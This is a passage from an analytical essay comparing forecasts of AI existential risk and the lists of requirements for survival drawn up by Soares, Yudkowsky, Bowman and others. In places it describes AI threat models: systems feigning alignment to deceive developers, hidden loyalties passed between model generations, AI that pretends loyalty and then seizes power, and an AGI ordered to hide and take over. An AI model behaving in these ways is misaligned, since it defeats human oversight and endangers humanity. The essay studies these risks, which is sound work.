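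| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad's overall estimate is tiny mainly because he assigns low probabilities to the premises about alignment difficulty and disempowerment. In his 2026 paper, he accepts that power would help an AI system achieve many different goals, but denies that the system would therefore try to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He is objecting to the content of the premises, so dividing the argument into fewer steps would not answer him.

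In the forum discussion, Carlsmith had doubted that many critics would accept his probabilities and object only to multiplying them. He expected most of the disagreement to concern the premises, and the reviewers' figures largely match this prediction. Lifland gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for possibility and catastrophe but higher ones for the other four premises, which together made his total six times as high. He put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI, including those that don't fit the premises, at about 35–40%.

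Soares's criticism still has some force, particularly for people with middling estimates. Rohin Shah filled in his own figures without looking at Carlsmith's and reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, though he later thought 4% was more accurate. He and Carlsmith may have reached similar totals because they weighed the evidence similarly, or because multiplying six moderately uncertain probabilities tends to give a number of about that size. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to only 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have been correcting for it, or allowing for catastrophes that the premises leave out.

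The ten-actor calculation gives another way to compare these views. Once APS systems are possible and there are strong incentives to build them, Carlsmith's original figures imply a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and Lifland's imply 49%. Suppose that ten independent actors each have the same chance of avoiding a catastrophe that nobody else can contain. Each actor would need to be about 99% safe to match Carlsmith's figure and 93% safe to match Lifland's. Neither made his estimate this way, and the comparison changes if there are three able actors instead of ten, or if they tend to fail together. But it shows how two people could agree that almost every developer will act safely and still disagree about whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in two. Developers have no track record with such systems that we could use to distinguish 93% from 99%.

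## The lists of requirements that pessimists have drawn up

The three conditions that Soares used against Carlsmith were only an illustration. In July 2022, in the post he published as So8res, he listed what he thinks humanity really needs in order to survive. The list has fifteen items under three headings, and he calls it incomplete:

1. The world must be in a state in which people can use AI to make things good. Some way of using an early AGI must exist that would keep the world from being destroyed, and a leading organisation must know about it and accept it. That organisation needs enough time to build an AGI, align it and put it to use, and no government may blunder in a way that stops it.
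2. Researchers must solve alignment well enough that good people could use AI safely. They have to play a central part in developing AGI, notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
3. The leading organisations must work well on the inside. Their teams have to care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and notice warning signs. They must not split up or leak what they know.

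According to Soares, having enough time very likely means either that for several years only one organisation can build AGI, or that every organisation that can build it is cautious and avoids pressuring the others.

Soares does not give the items separate probabilities, so he did not reach his estimate of more than 90% for ruin by multiplying them. But someone could reach such a figure that way without being pessimistic about any single item. If fifteen independent items each have an 86% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 10%. Someone who gave probabilities only to the three headings would have to put each at 46% to get the same result.

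He leaves misuse out of his estimate because he expects that people who had overcome all these obstacles would be reasonable about the rest, so the remaining dangers look much more manageable to him. He accuses others of neglecting this kind of conditioning. He also allows that humanity might avoid the alignment problem altogether, for example by learning to copy human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. That possibility sets a minimum chance of survival, which he thinks is low.

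A commenter, titotal, objected that Soares had left out the premise that an early rogue AI would be certain to defeat humanity. Bensinger defended the premise, arguing that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. He noted that in Go, only a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI.

### Requirements that can replace each other

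Alex Lintz, who had discussed the model with Soares, published a simpler version the same year, and he states the premise about rogue AI openly. His list has three "pillars": technical alignment, sound decisions by each developer about whether to release a system, and enough coordination that no developer feels forced to hurry. In one of his scenarios, the leading American companies join forces and get far ahead of everyone else. The US government then breaks up their coalition under antitrust law, and one of the companies releases an AGI early because it fears the others will.

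Lintz's pillars can partly make up for each other, unlike the items in a strict chain of required successes. He imagines that humanity needs 100 points in total, with at least a few from each pillar, so it could score 33, 33 and 34, or 90, 5 and 5. For instance, if researchers learned to read an AGI's thoughts reliably, even a mediocre developer could easily tell whether a system was safe. Soares also says that some of his items trade off against each other, but a plain list of things that must go right doesn't show this.

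Someone who treats Lintz's three pillars as separate requirements will get a much lower chance of survival than his model implies. Suppose that each pillar's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the others. The chance that all three score at least a third of 100 is 30%, while the chance that they add up to at least 100, with none below 5, is about 75%. These scores are made up, and Lintz uses the points only as an aid to intuition.

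Lintz thinks humanity may well fail, because the usual way to survive is to do fairly well on three difficult problems at once. But he gives no overall probability, and he warns against calculating one by multiplying 10% by 10% by 10%.

### Getting alignment right the first time

Soares says he mostly agrees with *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a June 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Most of its 43 numbered points explain why alignment is hard or why some proposal would fail. Restating them as requirements for a good outcome produces a much shorter list. For example, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can yet build an AI that wants exactly what humanity wants, and that nobody can build a powerful AI that reliably lets people correct it. Building either one might be enough, so these two points are not two separate requirements.

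He puts most weight on getting alignment right on the *first critical try*, the first time people run an AI system capable of killing everyone if it is badly aligned. Engineers normally learn from failures, but after this one nobody would be left to learn. A team with a 10% chance of success at each attempt would probably fail if it had only one, but with twenty attempts its chance of succeeding at least once would be 88%, even if it learned nothing along the way.

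Yudkowsky gives several reasons why practising on weaker systems may not be enough. Developers can safely make mistakes only while a system is too weak to do great harm, so whatever makes it behave well must carry over to situations unlike any in its training. Some problems may not appear until a system is powerful. For example, it might deceive its developers by pretending to be aligned. If such deception is about halfway through the order in which problems appear, roughly half of the problems will first appear after it.

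Other developers make the task harder. Yudkowsky expects that five more actors will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, so researchers have a deadline. A safe but weak system won't help, because someone else will build a stronger one. The first careful developer must therefore use its AGI for a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to prevent others from building an AGI that destroys the world. His standard example is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which most advanced AI runs, though he says he doesn't recommend this. He also thinks that a civilisation likely to survive would have a written plan and many people who looked for flaws in it without being told to, and in 2022 he saw neither.

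Yudkowsky is pessimistic even though his standard for success is low. He would accept a useful AGI that had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he says that if there are any survivors, researchers have solved alignment. He also thinks the problem can be solved in principle, and guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

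MIRI's overview, *The Problem*, also lists success on the first critical try as a requirement, and adds that a crash programme would need leaders with the expertise to reject every bad proposal, even if at first that meant rejecting all of them. MIRI thinks too few people have the necessary judgement, and doubts that even a well-funded programme would recognise a solution that works. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response in the near future. Soares's estimate is similar, but he did not make it conditional on governments failing to act.

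In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a participant asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook was due mainly to technical or social difficulties, and he answered technical. Even if the social situation were vastly better, he said, a few coordinated projects could do nothing to prevent somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone between three months and two years later. On this view, most of the other items on the pessimists' lists hardly affect the overall odds. But technical and social difficulties are hard to separate even in his answer, since the technical obstacle he describes is the lack of any means to stop a reckless actor.

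### A project that deserves to win

If one careful developer is to build AGI first, it must be the right kind. An AI researcher once asked Yudkowsky what such a project would look like. He replied with six requirements, and several grades for each, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 and published in 2022.

| Dimension | What Yudkowsky considers adequate |
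|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Everyone agrees to keep findings secret, and colleagues learn only what they need to know |
| Operational security | Major governments cannot quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Those in charge put not destroying humanity first, and want to preserve the rights of all sentient beings |
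| Alignment mindset | A technical leader who can invent deep new safety measures has almost unlimited influence |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

Yudkowsky thinks secrecy matters so much because he expects a dangerous period lasting at least a year. During this period, the developers can't yet align their AGI well enough to use it for a pivotal act, but anyone who obtains the code can remove the safeguards and destroy the world. If the code leaks to several states, at least one will probably misjudge the danger, and each will fear the others.

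The commitment to the common good concerns what happens after success. Yudkowsky expects the first aligned AGI to be limited and to need constant supervision, so the people who run it would have a veto over every later use of such technology. They could use it to permanently prevent most of what is valuable. He thinks a universe in which 99.9% of thinking beings have no civil rights, because someone on Earth decided that digital minds aren't people, could be much worse than one in which an AI has killed everyone.

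The six dimensions partly conflict. Military-grade security would be excellent, but a project would probably have to get it from a state, and Yudkowsky doubts that the project could then keep a trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. Merging projects doesn't help much, because if one keeps secrets well and the other only moderately well, the combined project will keep them only moderately well.

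In 2017 he knew of no project that qualified. He guessed that the AI company DeepMind might have a chance if it improved in four of the six dimensions. He called alignment mindset "the real killer", because people who lack it can't tell who has it. He wrote that a new project would essentially have to trust either him or Soares, although he didn't rule out one with Christiano in technical command. This makes the requirement very hard to assess from outside, because if only three people can recognise adequate work, their doubts about everyone else's work are almost the only evidence that the requirement is unmet.

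Amadori thinks that who runs a private project hardly matters, because no private project would keep control of a superintelligence. The company's own government would take over the project first. If that government failed to act, a foreign state would steal the technology and sabotage the project, or a manipulative person would rise to the top of the company. If Amadori is right, the requirement for trustworthy command applies mainly to governments, and no company can meet it, however careful it is.

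### What governments would have to get right

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares four strategies that governments could follow, each with its own requirements. It rates each strategy by the risk of losing control of AI, of misuse, of war between great powers, and of *lock-in*, in which the world gets permanently stuck with something harmful such as a global dictatorship.

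| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the means to halt AI worldwide, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US national project races to superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments mostly leave companies alone | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

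The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and they give no probabilities. For the US national project, they also list seven ways to fail. Turned round, these become seven requirements:

- The United States stays ahead of China.
- Dangerous capabilities don't reach terrorists or rogue states.
- The race doesn't lead to war or sabotage.
- Limits of hardware or software don't stop progress.
- The project aligns its AI systems.
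- It turns its lead in AI into a decisive advantage over other states.
- Nobody uses the AI to seize power, and the government is still willing to take the steps needed to secure the world.

Any failure on the list would make the project fail, but Barnett and Scher say only that many of them would be catastrophic. If superintelligence proved too hard to build, for example, the project would fail, but there would be no superintelligence to endanger anyone. Multiplying the seven probabilities would therefore give the project's chance of success, which could be considerably lower than humanity's chance of survival.

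Mutual threats of sabotage would work only if each state could see what its rivals were doing and stop them before they gained a decisive lead. Security at AI projects would have to keep out terrorists but still let in foreign spies. Even if all this worked, states that no longer feared each other might still hurry towards superintelligence for economic reasons and fail to align it. Barnett and Scher know of no satisfactory account of how governments could continue to leave companies alone without a major risk of extinction. The endings they can imagine for this approach would require alignment to be fairly easy.

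These pessimists favour a worldwide halt, which would also require many things to go right. Governments would have to agree that it was necessary, find and monitor the relevant computer chips, and enforce the ban for years or decades without turning it into a tool of oppression. A halt is also an incomplete strategy, because humanity would still have to decide when and how to resume.

No single chain of requirements covers all four strategies, so the overall chance of a good outcome is the average of the chances under each strategy, weighted by how likely the world is to follow it. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has a 20% chance of pursuing a halt, which would succeed 80% of the time, and an 80% chance of pursuing something else, which would succeed 10% of the time. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%. Two-thirds of that comes from the halt, which the world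 will probably not pursue, and someone who estimated only the requirements of the most likely strategy would leave it out.

Amadori's three filters (war, misaligned AI and dictatorship) are meant to avoid this problem by applying to every strategy. All of them involve pressure to cut corners. Cutting one more corner gives a developer an advantage and probably won't be what causes the catastrophe, so each developer has a reason to do it. A state that fears total defeat will accept a great deal of risk from its own AI.

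Amadori expects the same fear to push a losing superpower beyond spying and covert sabotage. It might attack the power grid, support a coup or invade, and nothing would reliably stop the conflict from becoming nuclear. Amadori is "very confident" that a state close to losing would commit open acts of war. Barnett and Scher are less sure how states would behave. They point out that countries have often sabotaged each other's weapons programmes, but outside wartime have rarely gone as far as destroying something like a data centre.

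Amadori also thinks that technical research can't get humanity past the second filter while the race continues, because it improves AI's capabilities faster than its safety. Amadori's example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train a system to produce answers that people rate highly. This made AI systems better behaved and far more useful, and so helped developers build more dangerous ones. Amadori predicts the same for research into how AI systems work internally, arguing that engineers can measure capability much more easily than safety. One example doesn't show that all safety research works this way, but if it does, work on one requirement can make another harder to meet.

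Passing all three filters would not guarantee a good outcome. Amadori expects power to keep concentrating even around weaker AI, and thinks people's preferences might change so much that we would hardly regard them as having survived.

### A longer list from someone less pessimistic

The longest list is in Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024), which doesn't conclude that humanity will probably fail. Bowman, who was then leading a technical safety group at Anthropic, set out what that company or a similar one would have to accomplish for things to go well. He divided the work into three periods. The first has nineteen goals and leads up to AI that can replace people in any job they can do remotely. The second, in which such AI exists but is not yet vastly better than people, has six. The third, which begins when AI is broadly superhuman, has none, because Bowman hopes that by then other institutions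 will be making the important decisions.

The pessimists would agree with many of Bowman's goals. The company has to protect its models from theft by the most capable states, keep its research secret, and be ready to stop development even if that endangers its finances. Bowman also wants its safety rules to pass what he calls the LeCun Test, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a critic of such worries. If another company adopted the rules and put someone who thought the dangers were mostly nonsense in charge of applying them, the rules should still keep its AI safe, or at least make any failure obvious. Such rules would give some protection against a reckless company, but only if it adopted them.

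Bowman doesn't present the 25 goals as independent requirements. He says some overlap and others are there only because they help achieve the rest. If they were independent and each had a 95% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be only 28%. He also thinks early mistakes need not be fatal. In the first period, alignment has to be good but not perfect, since developers won't yet trust AI with the most important decisions and will probably catch bad behaviour before it causes a global catastrophe. In the second period, AI systems can do much of the remaining research.

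Bowman therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about what happens before the critical moment, and agrees that such a moment will come. By the end of the second period, he writes, developers must have "fully, perfectly" solved the central problems of alignment, or some almost equally hard problem whose solution would rule out a catastrophic loss of control. After that, they are unlikely to recover from major errors. Contributors to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog were less hopeful in 2025 about getting that far. Before relying on AI that could sabotage their work, they would like to be confident that a model which seems aligned really is. They think researchers are unlikely to understand this well enough in time, and even less likely to know that they do.

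Bowman's plan also conflicts with the pessimists' requirements. He says that keeping up with the most advanced developers, within strict safety limits, is perhaps the top priority of the first period, because a company that falls behind can do less useful safety research. This might be right for a single company, but if several follow the same advice, they put pressure on each other, which Soares thinks capable organisations must deliberately avoid.

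### How the lists compare

Four requirements recur in these lists: alignment has to work, careful people need enough time, dangerous knowledge must not spread, and those in charge must recognise danger. The table calls these alignment, time, secrecy and judgement. For Barnett and Scher, the table covers only the US national project.

| List | Shared requirements | Found only on this list | Misuse | Aftermath | Probability |
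|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | All four | The leading team doesn't split up | Left out | Partly: AGI must be used to protect the world | Over 90% for ruin |
| Lintz | Alignment, time, judgement | None | Left out | Left out | None |
| *AGI Ruin* | Alignment, time, judgement | A written plan for survival | Left out | Partly: a pivotal act | None |
| Yudkowsky, *Six Dimensions* | All four | Leaders committed to the common good | Only through leaks | Included | None |
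| Barnett and Scher | Alignment, time, secrecy | Technical limits don't stop the project | Included | Included | None |
| Amadori | Alignment, time, judgement | The public understands superintelligence | Only as seizure of power | Included | None |
| *The Checklist* | Alignment, secrecy, judgement | Developers take the welfare of AI systems seriously | Included | Left to other institutions | None |

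Alignment is the only requirement on every list. Only Soares gives a probability for his list, and it doesn't account for misuse, so adding the dangers from the other lists would further lower the chance of a good outcome. The size of the drop depends on how likely those dangers are once the problems on his list are solved.

The agreement among the lists is weaker evidence than it looks because the lists are not independent. Soares, Yudkowsky, Barnett and Scher all wrote for or worked at MIRI, Lintz started from a conversation with Soares, and Amadori recommends a book by Yudkowsky and Soares as an introduction to the danger of misaligned AI. Bowman's agreement counts for more because he works for a company building the technology and expects a different result.

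Some lists also count the same requirement more than once. Soares's list includes time under all three headings. The leading organisation needs enough time to build, align and use an AGI. Researchers need a lot of it unless they can divide up the work. Teams must keep their insights secret partly so that they have, say, three years to work on alignment instead of six months. If someone put the chance of having enough time at 50% and entered it three times as though the entries were independent, those entries alone would reduce the estimated chance of survival to 12.5%. If the second and third entries are instead each 95% likely once the earlier ones hold, the figure is 45%.

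Yudkowsky's six dimensions contain a similar overlap. Research closure keeps a project from giving away its lead, security keeps others from stealing it, and the resource requirement is that the project has a lead. Closure and security can both belong on the list because publishing a secret and losing it to a spy are different failures. But anyone who then estimates the chance of a two-year lead has to assume that the project has kept its secrets, or they will count the danger of leaks twice.

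Barnett and Scher's list includes sabotage and war twice, as failures in their own right and as ways rivals could prevent the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. A forecaster who has already accounted for the chance of war should estimate the chance of that advantage assuming no war has happened.

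## The requirements that remain if alignment is solved

Soares expects a world that has met his requirements to manage the remaining dangers, but other authors expect disaster even if developers learn to make AI do what they intend. A method for doing this would not ensure that every developer uses it, and it would not determine what developers and their customers want AI to do.

Four dangers come up repeatedly. An owner of AGI may attack before anyone else can, someone may use AI to make a weapon that kills most of humanity, a small group may seize a government, or people may slowly lose their influence as AI takes over their work. Preventing each danger is a separate requirement only if it could still happen after alignment is solved and the other requirements are met.

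### The owner who strikes first

The most obvious kind of reckless actor is a developer who skips the safe method because it is slower, more expensive or reduces performance. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that unrestricted systems will always be easier to build, because understanding the world as deeply as possible is a simple, fixed goal, while safeguards depend on society agreeing which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Removing safeguards is also cheap. In 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus.

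This developer needs a separate entry under Carlsmith's modest standard for solving alignment, because a single developer can meet that standard. The separate entry is unnecessary if alignment counts as solved only when every powerful system is safe.

Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), describes a disaster in which every AI does exactly what its owner wants. The argument has four steps:

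1. The first AGIs follow orders and do not pursue the good of humanity in general. Obedience is easier to build, makes it possible to correct mistakes, and suits the people in charge, who like power.
2. Nobody uses an early AGI for a pivotal act. If progress is fairly slow, the first systems can't simply disable all rival projects. Their owners would have to hack into those projects and then monitor the world, at the risk of nuclear war, and they may lack the nerve.
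3. AGIs that can improve themselves therefore spread to more and more owners.
4. One of these owners tells an AGI to hide, build its own factories, make itself smarter and take over. Whoever does this first probably wins.

Herd compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. In this case they play only once, so nobody can punish a betrayal later, and the number of players keeps growing.

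Growth in the number of owners makes such an attack much more likely. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance per year of launching one. If there are always three owners, the chance of five years without an attack is 86%. If there are three in the first year and the number doubles every year, the chance falls to 39%.

A commenter argued that the second and fourth steps conflict. If a surprise attack can permanently defeat every rival, a pivotal act can work too, and the first owner could carry one out. If no attack can do that, striking first doesn't secure victory, because someone else can build a new AGI and displace the attacker. Herd accepted that the same abilities would allow both a surprise attack and a pivotal act, but answered that decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst owner would be the most likely to act.

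After further discussion, Herd decided that the first groups with AGI probably would attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before the technology spread. This is a large concession, because the disaster he first described happens only if nobody attempts one. Another commenter was less sure that anyone would try, because a pivotal act would be illegal, no company seemed to be planning one, and the United States never attacked the Soviet atomic project, although doing so might have preserved its nuclear monopoly.

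The fourth step also requires warfare that favours the attacker or the side with the smarter AI, using weapons that are cheap or that people can develop in secret. Herd cites Eli Tyre, who finds these assumptions reasonable because of adverse selection, meaning that would-be attackers will choose whatever method has these features. The main counterevidence is that nuclear powers have avoided destroying each other so far, though there are only nine of them. Herd thinks humanity could live for a while with a handful of superintelligences under different governments, especially if they shared the gains from AI widely enough to reduce the urge to strike first. He doesn't expect this to last indefinitely, or to work once "teenagers and other malcontents" have AGI.

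Herd's argument is itself a chain of four steps to disaster. If each step is 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is 24%, so someone could find every step plausible and still expect disaster to be avoided.

"No owner strikes first" depends mostly on another requirement, adequate governance. If governments keep AGI from spreading, few people will be able to strike, so a forecaster who has already assumed adequate governance should think this requirement likely to be met. If it isn't met, Herd expects extinction or a permanent dystopia, because the most ruthless owner has the best chance of winning.

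### Misuse and the spread of dangerous knowledge

Herd considers an attacker who wants to rule the world. Nielsen worries that superintelligence could help people who want to destroy it find a *recipe for ruin*, a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill everyone, or more than 90% of people. This is a more extreme version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which also covers technologies that are expensive and difficult to make. Nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin, but Nielsen's candidates include an engineered virus, an easily built nuclear weapon, and *mirror bacteria*, whose molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones, so immune systems might fail to recognise them.

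All of this could happen even if every AI did what it was told. Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature always has dangerous uses as well as good ones. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern medicine and electronics, but also nuclear weapons. One developer can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but armed forces and people who object to any limit on the search for truth will want systems that don't refuse. Nielsen concludes that the danger comes from the power AI confers, whether people or rogue machines use it. Like Amadori, he thinks much alignment work makes matters worse by speeding up the development of dangerous AI.

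Some people do want to bring about the end of the world. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, predicted an apocalypse, and its leaders then tried to cause one. The historian Charles Townshend writes that police found the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen takes this as a warning, because superintelligence could supply the competence that such groups have lacked. But the cult's failure to kill more people also shows how much can go wrong between having a weapon and using it, and part of the work of using a weapon is physical.

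Nielsen gives what he considers the best reply to his own argument. Humanity can control the equipment used to make viruses, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and rely on the police and intelligence agencies. Superintelligent AI could help with all of these. Humanity has also dealt with thousands of inventions by fixing problems as they arose. Very few people want to destroy the world, so defenders should have far more AI than attackers. If AI helps defence more than attack, its spread could make people safer.

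He answers that this works only if institutions can keep up, and that defence is sometimes much harder than attack. Anyone can start a fire for nothing. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it, even though people had been improving their defences for thousands of years. Defence against a cheap weapon is possible, but it can be slow to develop and cost several times as much as the damage that still gets through. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) recommends several layers of imperfect defences, so that one layer stops what another misses. It finds that the balance between attack and defence differs from one field to another and is uncertain overall, so a threat to humanity's existence may remain even after alignment is solved.

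Humanity avoids this kind of disaster if there is no recipe for ruin within AI's reach, or if defences stop people from using one. If there is a 50% chance that such recipes exist, and a 60% chance that defences would hold against all of them if they do, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%. An estimate based only on the defences would be 60%, which is too pessimistic.

The first of these figures is largely guesswork. Nielsen thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis is probably true, but an acquaintance he greatly respects considers it extremely unlikely. They discussed it at length, and neither could prove the other wrong. Nielsen attributes their disagreement to their different kinds of expertise.

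Avoiding misuse is a separate requirement from alignment, because an obedient AI is more useful to a murderer than a disobedient one. The two might not be separate if a single superintelligence came to dominate all the others. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes told Nielsen that alignment would then be the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only one part of making AI safe, and that companies will pay for that part anyway.

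It is less clear how often misuse would threaten human survival. Nielsen uses "existential risk" as shorthand that includes disasters killing "only" hundreds of millions or billions of people. Someone who defines a good outcome as avoiding extinction should count only attacks that kill everyone, directly or through the war and collapse that follow.

### A coup without soldiers

Even dictators depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could replace all of them, allowing a handful of people, or even one person, to take over a country, including an established democracy.

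A head of state could openly demand AI soldiers that obey the commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has made clear which takes priority, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

Alternatively, once obedient AI had replaced the researchers at an AI company, the chief executive could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until some of the loyal systems controlled weapons. A third possibility is that a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves, then use it to hack the army's robots or quickly build their own. They wouldn't have to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

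Solving alignment would not stop people from using AI to seize power, and may encourage them to try. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that people will be less willing to attempt a coup with AI that might turn on them. A coup could therefore be more likely if alignment succeeds than if it visibly fails. Forethought also considers AI that only pretends to be loyal, which might help its owner seize power and then take that power for itself. A forecaster should count this only once, as an AI takeover.

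The strongest reason to expect that coups won't succeed is that nearly everyone would lose from them, including most people who are powerful now. No general or chief executive can be sure of ending up in charge, so they all have reason to support rules that restrain them. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that developers check their models for hidden loyalties. It believes that such measures could make the risk very low if work on them started right away. A leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these safeguards, but not all. Power might also stay widely spread without any special effort, because rivals could catch up with the leading company if AI speeds up its own development only slightly.

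A coup in one country would decide the future of the world only if that country came to dominate the rest, which Forethought thinks is possible if it had a large enough lead in AI. 80,000 Hours says the path from seizing one institution to making all the important decisions about the future might be long, since no government makes all of them today.

If that happened, most people might well survive. AI could create enough wealth for them to live better than the richest people do today, and rulers whose power was completely secure would have less reason to repress anyone. 80,000 Hours finds these hopes plausible but not very convincing. People willing to seize power may well be cruel or selfish. The Khmer Rouge, for example, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Even kind rulers might impose their moral blind spots on everyone else. The regime would also be very hard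 to remove, because strikes and uprisings would have little effect on an automated economy and army, and AI could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death.

Avoiding such a coup is therefore a separate requirement for a lasting and flourishing future. An author who counts any future without an AI takeover as a good outcome can leave this requirement out.

### Losing influence without a coup

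People could also lose power without anybody seizing it, which Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call *gradual disempowerment*. Companies now need workers, states need productive citizens, and any culture that lasts has to keep its members alive and able to work. If AI does the work, all three needs weaken. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies. Elections might continue, but the government would have less reason to serve the voters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kulveit and colleagues' end point as a state that AI governs effectively but without democratic participation, reached through an almost irreversible drift.

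Armies might also replace people with AI. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), commanders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and possibly cheaper, and not adopting it may look irresponsible. Operations would then become too complex for people to oversee, and there might be nobody left to disobey a terrible order. Each country might therefore do best to insist that its enemies keep humans in control of their weapons.

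Mowshowitz is among the most pessimistic about gradual disempowerment. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he calls it the baseline scenario even if alignment is solved, unless something more dramatic goes wrong first. He thinks humans are unlikely to survive it for long.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most detailed objection. It accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. People who no longer earn wages can still own property, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, competition among AI workers, which are easy to copy, may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. The owners' spending would also influence the kind of culture AI produces.

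In such a world power might be extremely concentrated, but people would still hold it. The critic finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose control if they all had truthful superintelligent advisers. There are few enough of them to reach an agreement, and dealing with each other repeatedly would make cooperation easier. The change would also be slow enough for people to respond as they came to understand it. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

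*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to construct the most convincing version of the danger, which requires more competitors and somewhat imperfect alignment. In this scenario, about twenty leading companies and several blocs of countries compete with each other. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they flatter users and play down long-term risks because that sells. People who hand over more decisions to AI get ahead of cautious people, and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Some come to think it is fine for AI to spend a growing share of the world's resources on its own pointless projects.

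Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the harm but none that limits it. In these accounts, societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which has rarely happened in history. But this objection isn't a reason to expect peace, because people's expectations about AI could cause serious conflict before the technology itself does, much as a false rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank.

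The critic's argument also conflicts with Herd's. Herd expects the owners of AGI to face a prisoner's dilemma that one of them can end by striking first, while *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that much the same people will play it many times and learn to cooperate. Which is more likely depends largely on whether one attack can be decisive. If it can, somebody may strike long before people have gradually lost their influence. Otherwise, there is much less reason to strike first. Someone who thinks both dangers are likely may be assuming that attacks are decisive in one case but not in the other.

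Of the four dangers, gradual disempowerment has the weakest case for being listed separately. If it happens because AI systems subtly mislead people, developers haven't fully solved alignment. If it leaves a small group in charge, it is another route to the concentration of power that a coup would bring. The remaining possibility is that AI faithfully serves its owners, but competition still leads all of them to lose power. The outcome depends on whether better advice from AI helps rivals stop competing or only helps them compete more effectively. The critic guesses that someone who gives extreme concentration of power a 20% chance would give this possibility about 2%.

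People also disagree about whether gradual disempowerment threatens survival. Mowshowitz expects it to end in extinction. The critic suggests that, at worst, people could shelter in bunkers while their AI systems compete, and then take control of what those systems have gained. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because the AI might be far wiser and less selfish than people. Cappelen and colleagues could count a world run by aligned AI as survival, but anyone who thinks a good outcome requires humans to stay in charge would consider it a failure.

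## Testing whether each requirement is really necessary

An item belongs in a chain of required successes only if humanity's chance of surviving without it is close to zero. One can test an item by supposing that it fails while everything else goes as well as it plausibly could, and then estimating humanity's chance of survival. If that chance is 30%, for example, the item is helpful but not required, and treating it as a requirement makes the overall estimate of survival too low.

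The word "plausibly" matters because people could survive almost any failure if a miracle followed. The rest of the imagined world has to be consistent with the failure. For example, if governments couldn't stop a reckless company, they probably wouldn't respond brilliantly to the disaster it caused.

In his replies to *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith wasn't sure what it would mean to be, say, 80% confident that humanity needs every item on a list. Anyone who gives humanity a real chance without them is denying that they are all necessary, and Carlsmith dislikes putting probabilities on his own probabilities. The test avoids this problem because it requires only an estimate of humanity's chance of survival if an item fails.

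### Time and competent researchers

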